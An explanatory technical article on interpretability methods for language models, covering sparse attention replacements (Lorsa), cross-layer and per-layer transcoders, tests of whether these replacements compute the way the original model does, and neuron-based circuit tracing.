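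One can replace a layer's attention heads with a larger number of simpler units, just as a transcoder replaces neurons with a larger number of features. Lindsey and others at Anthropic tried this with multitoken transcoders, in which each feature carries information between tokens using its own weighted mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. A single feature can then capture an operation that is spread across several heads, but the attention patterns still come from the original model.

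He and colleagues, who belong to the OpenMOSS group at Fudan University, instead train units that compute their own patterns. They call the method low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. Each Lorsa head reads a single number from every earlier position and writes along a single direction:

$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h \left(w_v^h \cdot x_j\right), \qquad \text{Lorsa}(X)_i = \sum_{h \in \text{Top-}K} z_i^h\, w_o^h$$

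Head $h$ has activation $z_i^h$ at position $i$, reads from direction $w_v^h$, and writes to direction $w_o^h$. Only the $K$ heads with the largest activations contribute at each position. Training minimizes the squared difference between the heads' combined output and that of the original attention layer, without requiring the heads to match the original attention patterns.

The replacements are much larger than the layers they imitate:

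| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate attention patterns | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters per layer, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters per layer, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

Lorsa has far fewer attention patterns than heads because groups of 64 or 128 heads share their query and key weights, so it separates what heads copy more finely than where they attend. Ideally each head would also have a one-dimensional query and key, but He and colleagues found that performance dropped significantly when they made these smaller. They kept the original size and shared the weights to limit the number of parameters. They acknowledge that a group with shared weights is almost an ordinary head with sparsity added to its outputs.

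### What the sparse heads do

About a quarter of the Lorsa heads that He and colleagues found span several original heads. For example, one Lorsa head in Pythia-160M performs induction only for the word "you", a job that two original heads share almost equally. It attends to an earlier "you" mainly because the current token matches a record of the token before that "you", as the standard account of induction predicts.

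In another example, Llama 3.1 8B reads "36+62=", and three Lorsa heads carry the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8. The last two overlap only at 6, and 36 is the only number from 27 to 43 that ends in 6, so the three heads identify the number exactly. Three more heads do the same for 62. This fits the addition circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where rough sizes and last digits follow separate paths. It also suggests that part of the separation already happens as attention moves the numbers.

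Lorsa heads seem to be about as easy to interpret as SAE features for attention outputs. In 24 automated comparisons of the two methods across layers of Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored significantly higher in six and significantly lower in three, and the other 15 showed no significant difference. Both methods scored lower in deeper layers.

### Complete replacement models

A complete replacement model combines transcoders for the MLPs with Lorsa for the attention layers. OpenMOSS introduced these models in February 2026, according to the release notes of *Llamascopium*, its library for training such components. That April, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced that Neuronpedia could generate the corresponding graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

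In these graphs, Lorsa heads are nodes alongside the transcoder features. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, selecting a head shows which query-side and key-side features contribute most to its attention, both as pairs and as totals for each feature. The same graph therefore shows what a head moved and why it attended where it did. The Lorsa set has about 16,000 heads per layer, with 64 active on each token, according to its label.

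The published example, the question about Dallas and Austin, shows that the tool works on a circuit already studied in other models. But Neuronpedia gives no reconstruction errors or replacement scores for it, so readers can't judge how much of the original model's attention the new nodes capture, or whether the complete graph explains the answer better than one with frozen attention patterns.

### Separate transcoders for queries and keys

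A small independent attempt on GPT-2 comes from nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong from November 2026. It uses three kinds of transcoder in every layer, one for the MLP, one for the values that heads copy, and one for the queries and keys. The third consists of two separate sparse networks. For head $h$, they reconstruct the query at position $t$ and the key at position $s$ as

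$$\hat{q}_t^{\,h} = b_Q^h + \sum_i a_{t,i}^{Q}\, u_{i,h}^{Q}, \qquad \hat{k}_s^{\,h} = b_K^h + \sum_j a_{s,j}^{K}\, u_{j,h}^{K}$$

The attention score is then $\hat{q}_t^{\,h} \cdot \hat{k}_s^{\,h} / 8$, where 8 is the square root of the head's dimension, 64. Training compares the resulting attention patterns with the original ones, a different target from Lorsa's.

Only about 10 to 20 features are active per token on each side, with more in later layers. With 15 on each side, a score has 225 pairs of features, few enough for a person to read. All the heads in a layer share the same features, but each head has its own output vectors $u$, so one feature can help explain why several heads attend to the same token. However, errors on the two sides compound. If the reconstructed query and key each keep 90% of the part that matters for a match, the score keeps only 81% of it.

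### Many heads, and more errors

Even when the feature pairs are clear, the computation may involve many heads. To stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from repeating "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of its heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, later heads start attending to it to compensate. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they had to intervene on fewer than half as many. They don't yet have a detailed account of this compensation or an automatic way to find the feature pairs that keep a head from attending elsewhere.

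The names they give to heads are also specific to each prompt, and a head that attends to aunts in one text may do something else in another. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, May 2026) introduced an interactive tool for investigating individual heads, modelled on the displays that show where a feature is active across a large body of text.

Another approach is to train the model itself to use less attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this with GPT-2, then trains CLTs on both the sparse and the original versions. Across ten pruned graphs, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key positions to account for 90% of the attribution through attention. In one case, it needed five heads, compared with more than 40 in the original. The sparse model's circuits are much easier to read, but it has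 had further training, and the original may compute the same answer differently.

Unlike freezing attention, replacing it also adds reconstruction errors in the attention layers to those in the MLPs. If features account for 80% of the input at each step, a path through two transcoder features keeps about 64% of the influence, while one that also passes through two Lorsa heads keeps about 41%. A complete graph can therefore explain more kinds of steps but trace less of the answer back to the prompt.

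## Whether the replacement computes the way the model does

A replacement model can match the original's answers but reach them by different steps, just as two programs can sort a list in different ways and always return the same result. Ameisen and colleagues call the degree to which the steps match mechanistic faithfulness. They measure it by making the same change in both models and comparing the effects.

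*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes computational unfaithfulness, a difference in outputs, from algorithmic unfaithfulness, a difference in the procedure behind them. Matching the outputs is necessary for matching the procedure, but researchers have no agreed way to measure algorithmic unfaithfulness.

Transcoders have some protection against this problem because they have to reproduce the output of every MLP, not just the final answer. Olah (2025) points out in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that two sorting programs whose memory matched after every step would probably have to be the same. But a transcoder can still compute a single MLP's output in the wrong way. Korznikov and colleagues' transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of just 0.01 but only partly recovered the known units of their test model.

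### Making the same change in both models

Ameisen and colleagues first tested whether their graphs predict how features affect one another. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn from the original model and measured the relative change in the activation of later features. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked every pair correctly. In the examples they plotted, few pairs had a large influence but no measured effect, or the reverse.

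This is good evidence that the graphs are a useful guide, but the test was partly bound to succeed because direct effects are almost certain to match when attention is frozen. The researchers also ignored the sign of each effect, so a pair of features could count in the graph's favour even if the graph showed one promoting the other and it actually suppressed it.

In a broader test, the researchers compared the whole local replacement model with the original. In both models, they froze attention, changed the residual stream at one token, and let the change spread through the later layers. At each layer, they subtracted each model's normal activations from its changed ones and compared the two resulting vectors. They tried adding a feature's encoder vector, adding a random direction, and changing an earlier feature, which they consider the most realistic of the three.

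One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 and an average normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are about 37 degrees apart and have a normalised squared error of exactly 0.4. This suggests that the effects were about the right size at first but pointed in a somewhat different direction.

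The match became much worse over later layers. The direction of the effects drifted gradually, but their size could become very inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation causes the errors in size. In the original model, a change that lengthens the residual stream vector also increases the number the model divides it by, which limits the effect. The local replacement model keeps the old number, so it lacks this limit.

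Larger CLTs reconstructed the MLPs more accurately but were slightly less faithful on this test, and their errors in magnitude were worse. Lower reconstruction error is therefore not a reliable sign that a CLT has learned the model's steps.

Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) performed broadly like CLTs, so the test gives no strong reason to prefer either design. Their effects pointed in about the right direction as often as those of CLTs, and their normalised error was lower one layer after the change. But errors then built up slightly faster in the largest PLTs, and Ameisen and colleagues suggest this may be because CLTs have shorter paths.

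### Copenhagen, Denmark and Copenhagen again

The two designs can still give different accounts of the same prompt. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the model has to answer "Denmark". The PLT graph for this prompt has the long chain of Copenhagen features described earlier. These features also activate a Denmark feature, and from there Copenhagen and Denmark features in successive layers reinforce each other.

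The CLT graph replaces the Copenhagen chain with features in layer 1 that write directly to later layers. This makes the graph easier to read but removes the mutual reinforcement. If the original model relies on that reinforcement, suppressing Denmark in a middle layer should weaken Copenhagen in later layers, but a reader of the CLT graph would have no reason to expect this.

Ameisen and colleagues say that the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here to the extent that the model itself contains the loop, but they don't establish that the model contains it. The example shows that a CLT can hide this kind of interaction. Checking whether it has requires a model whose steps are already known.

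### A two-step network that becomes one step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes such a test. The researchers built a small network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The network has two MLP layers and no attention.

The first layer has four neurons:

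$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \qquad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1)$$

$$g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \qquad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1. If they are the same, both are 0. The other two neurons do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron, which checks whether both pairs differ:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

| a, b, c, d | e, f, g, h | i | Answer |
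|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | True |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | False |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | False |

Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer, and also per-layer transcoders, on all 16 possible inputs. Both reconstructed the MLP outputs perfectly.

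With enough pressure toward sparsity, the CLT replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table of eight working features, all in the first layer. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the correct values for both layers. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding values.

For example, a feature with the encoder vector (1, −1, 1, −1) has a value of 4 on the first input in the table and at most 2 on any other. With a threshold of 3, it is active only on that input. It can write e = 1 and g = 1 to the first layer and i = 1 to the second, without a second feature reading e or g.

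The original network needs the second step. If we cut the connection between its layers, so that the second neuron can't read the first four, i is always 0. From a graph of the CLT, we would wrongly conclude that this cut makes no difference. The second-layer PLT learned the right step. It could have read a, b, c and d directly, since they are still in the residual stream, but its encoder used only e, f, g and h.

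### Whether a shortcut matters if the answers match

In an online discussion of the work, one reader argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The reader suggested testing the CLT on inputs other than 1 and −1.

Such a test could reveal an error in the example feature above. On the input (0.8, −0.8, 0.8, −0.8), the original network gives e = 0.6 and g = 0.6, so i = 0.2. The feature's activation is 3.2. If it writes i = 1 at its usual activation of 4, it writes i = 0.8 here. That is four times the original network's value, even though the lookup table is exact on the 16 training inputs.

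One of the researchers agreed that the test was interesting but did not accept that it defines faithfulness. Two programs could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. Their outputs would match on every new input, even though their steps would be different.

The reader's criterion is enough for predicting what a model will output, but not for finding out whether the model calculated an answer or remembered it, or whether its written reasoning describes what it did. The perturbation tests are more demanding than tests on new inputs because they change the intermediate values. For example, stopping the repeated addition one step early would produce a different error from changing a digit in the school method.

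Another reader asked whether the missing step matters when a single layer could do the whole task. The researchers replied that a cross-layer transcoder is supposed to show how the original network solved the task, and that the network used two steps.

### Why training can reward the shortcut

A much shallower network can often approximate a deep network's behavior, although it usually needs many more units. A CLT is well suited to learning shallow approximations because it has a very large number of features, and each can write to all later layers. Its training loss also penalizes these approximations very little.

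The sparsity penalty concatenates a feature's decoder vectors before taking the norm, so a feature that writes equally to $N$ layers counts as about $\sqrt{N}$, while separate features for each layer would count as $N$. The tanh in the penalty makes the difference larger.

In the Boolean network, take the feature that recognises (1, −1, 1, −1), and set $\lambda = c = 1$. Writing e = 1 and g = 1 to the first layer costs $\tanh(\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.89$. The CLT then has two ways to produce i = 1:

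- It can give the same feature a second decoder vector. The total cost rises to $\tanh(\sqrt{3}) \approx 0.94$.
- It can use a second-layer feature that reads e and g, as the original network does. This adds $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$, for a total of 1.65.

The faithful description incurs a penalty about 75% larger and reconstructs the outputs no better. A TopK CLT does not penalize extra decoder vectors as long as the number of active features stays the same.

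The incentive follows from the loss, so it applies to large CLTs too, but it is less clear how often it produces a shortcut. The toy CLT had 32 features in its first layer and only 16 inputs to learn, so it had room to memorise everything. Language has far too many possible inputs to memorise, and the researchers acknowledge that a CLT may then have to learn the intermediate steps. CLTs don't always skip steps, since the CLT graph for the Dallas question includes the intermediate step, Texas.

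*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns of a similar problem outside CLTs, in language models trained to have mostly zero weights. Researchers who look only for small circuits that perform a task well may get misleading explanations.

### Early layers in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

If CLTs take shortcuts in language models, their early layers should do a disproportionate share of the computation. To test this, the researchers who built the Boolean network trained a CLT and PLTs on GPT-2 small, with about 10,000 features per layer and 100 million tokens of web text. They tuned both to have about 12 to 15 active features per layer. To make the comparison fair, they trained all the PLTs together with a single summed loss.

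The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the PLTs had similar numbers across layers. This difference between the CLT's layers is therefore unlikely to come from GPT-2's activations alone.

On Gemma 2 2B, researchers compared attribution graphs from a publicly released CLT with graphs from the Gemma Scope PLTs. The prompts included memorised texts, sentences the researchers had written, and random sentences from the internet. They give the number of prompts as 60 in one place and 45 in another. For each graph, they measured how much of the positive contribution to the most likely next token came from each layer's features. The contributions were spread fairly evenly over the layers with the PLTs, but nearly all of them came from the first two layers with the CLT.

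These results fit the theory, but a faithful CLT would shift activity toward early layers too. If one Copenhagen feature correctly replaces seven copies, all of its activity counts toward the layer where it reads the stream, even though it writes to seven layers. The results don't show how much of the shift comes from merging copies and how much from skipping steps. The Gemma comparison also uses transcoders from different groups, so differences in training could contribute to the shift.

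The pattern may also depend on the training method. In Zhuo and colleagues' CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base, which uses a different rule for choosing active features, most middle layers had more active features than the average layer.

### Two accounts of a memorised licence

The researchers then looked at a case where the two kinds of transcoder led them to opposite conclusions. The MIT License, a software licence that appears in many code repositories, contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with almost 100% probability. It could be recalling the text, using general knowledge of English, or both.

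| | PLT graph | CLT graph |
|---|---|---|
| Features that promote "sell" | Forms of the word "sell", and present-tense verbs in general | Forms of the word "sell" |
| What activates them | Other features for "and/or", software licences and lists of verbs, with some direct links from the licence's words | Mostly first- and second-layer features for individual words, or features that are always active |
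| Interpretation | General grammar, with a small correction from memory | A memorised lookup |

The present-tense features were the most important difference, because the researchers found nothing like them in the CLT. To test whether these features were real, they had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active in the expected places on 11 of the prompts with lists and on none of the others. When the researchers set the features to −0.7 times their usual activation, Gemma wrote "selling" instead of "sell". In a licence the researchers made up, the same change produced words such as "publishing" and "printing".

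This is good evidence that the features represent something general, since they also work on text that Gemma can't have memorised. It is weaker evidence that Gemma relies on them to recite the MIT License. The features are in late layers and promote present-tense verbs almost directly, so suppressing them would make "sell" less likely whatever mechanism produced it.

The researchers say they don't know which account is right. Gemma may use a shallow lookup, in which case the CLT is faithful and the PLTs show intermediate steps that Gemma doesn't compute. A reader suggested a simpler explanation, that this CLT had failed to learn one feature. The researchers replied that the loss encourages CLTs to miss features in the middle of a computation, so such failures shouldn't be treated as isolated accidents. One example can't settle this, but it would help to compare several CLTs trained with different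 penalties and see whether the missing features return.

### Detecting and preventing shortcuts

In a CLT, several layers adding to the same feature independently look the same as a later layer reading an intermediate result and turning it into something new. To test directly which is happening, the researchers propose blocking the information that passes from the earlier layer to the later one. The behavior should survive if the layers are independent, but it should fail, as it does in the Boolean network, if the later layer needs the intermediate result.

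They also suggest several changes to training, none of which they had tested systematically:

- Penalize large differences in the number of active features between layers. This could force the CLT to invent features for layers that do little.
- Let each feature write only to the next few layers. In a model with 80 layers, a window of five would need at most 400 decoder blocks instead of 3,240. The CLT could still take shortcuts within the window, but not across the whole model.
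- Reward features whose activations track those of the model's neurons.
- Add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors separately instead of joining them first.

The researchers considered the last option the most promising because a feature that writes to $N$ layers should then be penalized as much as $N$ features. When Hansen briefly tried it on Qwen3, the distribution of active features across layers changed little.

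One likely reason is that the tanh still limits the penalty on each feature. In the Boolean example, the shortcut's two decoder vectors have lengths of $\sqrt{2}$ and 1. Adding these lengths raises its penalty from 0.94 to $\tanh(2.41) \approx 0.98$, still far below the faithful version's 1.65. To make the penalties equal, tanh would have to be applied to each length before adding, which gives 0.89 + 0.76 = 1.65. This would remove the lower penalty for shortcuts, but also the lower penalty for merging seven copies of Copenhagen, which is the main reason to train a CLT.

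### A transcoder that memorises its data

Using PLTs avoids shortcuts across layers, but a transcoder can be unfaithful even within one layer. Olah demonstrates this with a network that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs. It can do this with two neurons per input:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Most inputs in the training data are zero, and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the right features.

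Olah then repeated one data point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, so that it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder learned a new feature that recognised this point and produced the whole answer:

$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

In this formula, $\lambda$ is a scale and $b$ is a threshold. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, for example, the feature has an activation of 3 − 2 = 1 on $p$ and writes exactly $p$. It is inactive on (1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder also adjusts the three ordinary features so that they are no longer active on $p$. It then uses one active feature for $p$ instead of three, which lowers its sparsity penalty.

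The original network treats $p$ like any other input, so this feature describes something that exists only in the transcoder. Olah calls it a datapoint feature. A transcoder learns one only if the data contains a repeated point and training rewards sparsity. In his experiments, the product of the amount of repetition and the weight on sparsity determined how strongly the transcoder memorised the point.

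A feature that recognises a text such as the MIT License, which probably appears many times in the data used to train transcoders, may reflect memorisation by the language model or only by the transcoder. Olah notes that models very likely do memorise some of their data, so researchers can't dismiss every such feature. He also asks readers to treat his note as preliminary and to have low confidence in its claims.

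### Matching the Jacobian

A transcoder that memorises $p$ gives the right output there, but responds wrongly to small changes in the input. The layer's Jacobian records these responses. For a layer of ReLU neurons, it is

$$J(x) = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{\text{out},j}\, w_{\text{in},j}^{T}$$

so it depends on which neurons are active, what they read and what they write. Olah therefore sees it as a natural summary of a layer's mechanism.

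For the first three inputs at the point $p$, the original network and the example datapoint feature have these Jacobians:

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the original network, each output depends only on its own input. In the transcoder, each depends on all three. Olah proposes adding the squared difference between the two matrices to the training loss:

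$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}} \rVert_F^2$$

In this example, the reconstruction error is 0, but the six wrong entries give a Jacobian penalty of 6. Calculating the full matrices would take an enormous amount of compute in a large model. Instead, one can multiply both Jacobians by the same random vector and compare the results, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant.

Adding this penalty removed the datapoint feature in Olah's toy model, although the features for the first three inputs remained slightly distorted. He says that in practice a transcoder could satisfy the penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active, which would change the Jacobian while adding little to the loss. He also says a perfect match may be undesirable. If the model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other things, the Jacobian will contain traces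 of those other things, and a transcoder shouldn't have to copy them.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measures how closely the Jacobians of six trained Gemma Scope transcoders match those of the MLPs they replace, in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. In late layers, the transcoders' similarity to the MLP's Jacobian was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than that of a sparse selection of the MLP's own neurons. Transcoder features that closely resembled neurons accounted for almost all of the match, while the other features explained only about 0.1. These transcoders are single-layer, so the results don't show how CLTs would compare, but they suggest that a transcoder can reconstruct an MLP's output well without matching its mechanism as faithfully as possible.

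### Checking a CLT against a known mechanism

Researchers can also test faithfulness by applying a CLT to a behavior already explained by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this with the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found that individual neurons promoted years later than the start year and suppressed earlier ones.

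Goodfire's researchers trained a CLT with 49,152 features in each of GPT-2's 12 layers. On average, 79 features were active per token, and the full replacement model had a token accuracy of 59%. They built a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and chose the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely answers. They then changed the start year and measured how much each feature promoted every possible answer.

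Some features clearly had to do with larger numbers, but they didn't work quite like the neurons:

- One of the strongest promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the start year. It would promote 62 even if the war had begun in 1790.
- Another was active only for start years from 6 to 14 and mainly promoted answers from 10 to about 30.
- A third was active only when the start year was 11.
- A fourth promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

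The researchers also found a feature that promoted even numbers after odd start years. In ordinary text, it was active before the second half of contrasting pairs, such as "pros and cons". The feature may be a real and rather abstract part of how GPT-2 works, but it had no clear counterpart in the earlier study.

The narrow features look like entries in a lookup table, as one would expect if CLTs prefer shortcuts. But the researchers chose the features using a single prompt about 1711, which favours features for years close to 11. Averaging over many start years might have produced a cleaner circuit.

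The two ways of interpreting a feature also gave conflicting results. The texts that most activated the first feature suggested that it depends on earlier dates, but its measured effects hardly changed with the start year. The feature for a start year of 11 had the reverse problem, since it was active after many other numbers in ordinary text. Goodfire suggests that measuring each feature's direct effect on the answer may miss how features work together. The study is good evidence that a CLT can find relevant features without much manual work, but it doesn't show that the CLT recovered the known mechanism.

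### When a faithfulness score prefers the worse circuit

To judge which of two circuits is the more faithful explanation, researchers usually use the faithfulness score introduced earlier, which compares outputs after replacing the signals from outside the circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that the wrong circuit can get the better score.

They compared pairs of circuits of the same size on four tasks in pretrained language models, including greater-than. For each pair, they calculated each circuit's faithfulness score on one set of prompts, then checked how often it gave the same answers as the full model on another set. For greater-than, they checked whether the predicted year was later than the start year. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the better score did worse on the second set.

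Four automatic search methods produced the circuits. The table shows the results of setting the outside signals to zero and of replacing them with signals from another prompt. The loss is the average performance gap, in percentage points, between the two circuits in a misranked pair.

| Search method | Misranked, signals from another prompt | Loss | Misranked, signals set to zero | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
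| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 44.1% | 4.07 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 37.6% | 1.44 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 39.9% | 1.40 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 | 42.9% | 11.75 |

The mistakes were common but usually small when the signals came from another prompt. Setting signals to zero made mistakes much more frequent and, for Edge-SP, much larger. Two other scores, based on differences between logits and between probabilities, had similar error rates when the signals came from another prompt.

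Geng and colleagues think circuits are misranked because their parts receive inputs they would never get in normal use. A circuit can then score well because it handles these strange inputs, even if it is a worse description of the model. To test this, they restored some of the signals from outside the circuit to their normal values in 100 misranked pairs, including some from small artificial models. In 96 pairs, restoring at least one set of signals corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. They tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair, so the result shows that unnatural inputs can cause misranking, but not that restoring a few signals chosen in advance would usually correct it.

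They tested circuits made of connections and attention heads, not CLTs or attribution graphs, so their error rates don't carry over directly. But tests of attribution graphs also put the model in unusual states, for example by setting features to negative activations or holding MLP outputs fixed. The measure Geng and colleagues used to choose the better circuit also compares only answers, not steps.

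## Other units of analysis and the present standing of the approach

A cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of compute to train, leaves part of every MLP's output unexplained and may skip steps that the model takes, so it is worth using only if its features are much easier to work with than the model's own neurons. In a March 2025 comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, both cross-layer and per-layer transcoders beat neurons on every metric.

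Nearly every neuron is slightly active on every token, so Ameisen and colleagues counted only activations above a threshold. This may have put neurons at a disadvantage, because a weak activation can still have a large effect on the output. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 0.2 and raises the answer's logit by 10 per unit of activation, while another has an activation of 3 and raises it by 0.1 per unit. The first adds 2 to the logit and the second adds 0.3, but a threshold of 1 keeps only the second. Arora and colleagues object that *Circuit Tracing* omits the simplest comparison, which is to replace the CLT with neurons and keep the tracing method the same.

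### Choosing neurons by their effect

Arora and colleagues ran a similar comparison with SAEs instead of CLTs. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a subject-verb agreement benchmark with four sentence templates. For example, the model has to prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". For each template, they selected units using 300 pairs of sentences and tested the resulting circuit on 40 other pairs.

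One argument is that earlier circuit studies made neurons look worse than they are by using the coordinates of the MLP's output, where $W_{\text{out}}$ has already mixed the neurons together. Circuits that used the neurons' own activations were about 100 times smaller.

SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller than these until the researchers also changed how they scored each unit's importance. They had used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient as a unit's activation moves in steps from one value to another. This took ten backward passes and gave imprecise scores. They switched to RelP, which needs one pass.

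RelP treats the model as linear on the prompt. Like attribution graphs, it freezes attention patterns and normalisation denominators, but it keeps the model's own neurons and linearises them too. Llama's activation function is $x \cdot \sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is a smooth curve from 0 to 1, and RelP holds $\sigma(x)$ constant. At $x = 2$, $\sigma(x)$ is 0.88, so the input's attribution is 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, which equals the output. The ordinary gradient is 1.09, which would give an attribution of 2.18.

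Llama also multiplies two numbers to get each neuron's activation. If the numbers are 2 and 3, multiplying each by its gradient credits both with 6, for a total of 12, although their product is only 6. RelP halves the gradient, so that each gets 3. With these rules, the total credit stays the same from one layer to the next. A neuron's score is then

$$\text{score}(v) = v(x)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

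where $v(x)$ is its activation, $m$ is the difference between the two verbs' logits, and the derivative comes from the linearised model. For paired sentences, the change in activation between them replaces $v(x)$.

With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons were almost perfectly faithful and complete, which closed the gap with SAEs trained on MLP outputs. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons at every token position, so these circuits contain a tiny fraction of them. RelP also outperformed integrated gradients when neither method used paired sentences, which matters because most real text has no natural counterpart for comparison.

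Neuron circuits gain faithfulness mainly by avoiding reconstruction errors, since the neurons are part of the model. Their main drawback is the number of connections. When Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and removed edges, they needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons, let alone edges, for a person to interpret easily.

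These results don't contradict those of Ameisen and colleagues, because the benchmark measures how few units can do the task, not whether the units are interpretable. Ameisen and colleagues also tested interpretability, and neurons scored far below transcoder features. Subject-verb agreement is also a simple task, although Arora and colleagues report further results on two Gemma 2 models that support their conclusions.

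### The Dallas question in neurons

Arora and colleagues traced the question about Dallas in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to see whether neuron circuits are also readable. After excluding 12 neurons by hand, they kept the 257 that accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely tokens. They picked out 23 of these with particularly meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had found matching groups of CLT features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

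The researchers multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" could change the model's top prediction, and suppressing "Texas" made the model name capitals of other states. They then tested a single "say a capital" neuron on 50 similar questions. Changing its activation alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them.

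This is good evidence that individual neurons can have an understandable role in a multi-step answer. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, and the other 234 also had high scores. Some of the 23 fit their groups only loosely. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and a "say Austin" neuron responds to words that end in "un".

The similarity to Claude's circuit doesn't show which units are better, because the two circuits come from different models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* compares neurons and transcoders within the same Gemma 3 models, but its transcoders each cover a single layer. Of these studies, only Ameisen and colleagues' compares neurons and CLTs in one model, and they selected the neurons by activation rather than effect. A better test would trace the same prompts with a CLT and with RelP, keep equal numbers of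 nodes, and have people label both sets without knowing which method produced each. Gemma 2 2B would be convenient because it has public CLTs, and Arora and colleagues have already compared its neurons with SAE features.

### Whether most neurons have one job

Cammarata's October 2026 essay for Goodfire, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further, arguing that a network's own mechanisms are its natural building blocks and that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. On this view, a neuron usually responds to several things because it has generalized from one to the next. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the example of a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

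Cammarata also reinterprets the well-known neuron that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars as a detector of V-shaped contours. According to IBTimes UK, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

In his audit of Qwen3-32B, he counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them poles. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) describes a second audit, of the older model GPT-2 XL. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of its neurons. With newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning.

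A sample of 500 has a margin of error of only about four percentage points. The standard for "one meaning" is a bigger source of uncertainty, because a broad enough description can cover almost any set of examples. Mowshowitz considers the essay solid work but warns that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a direct comparison.

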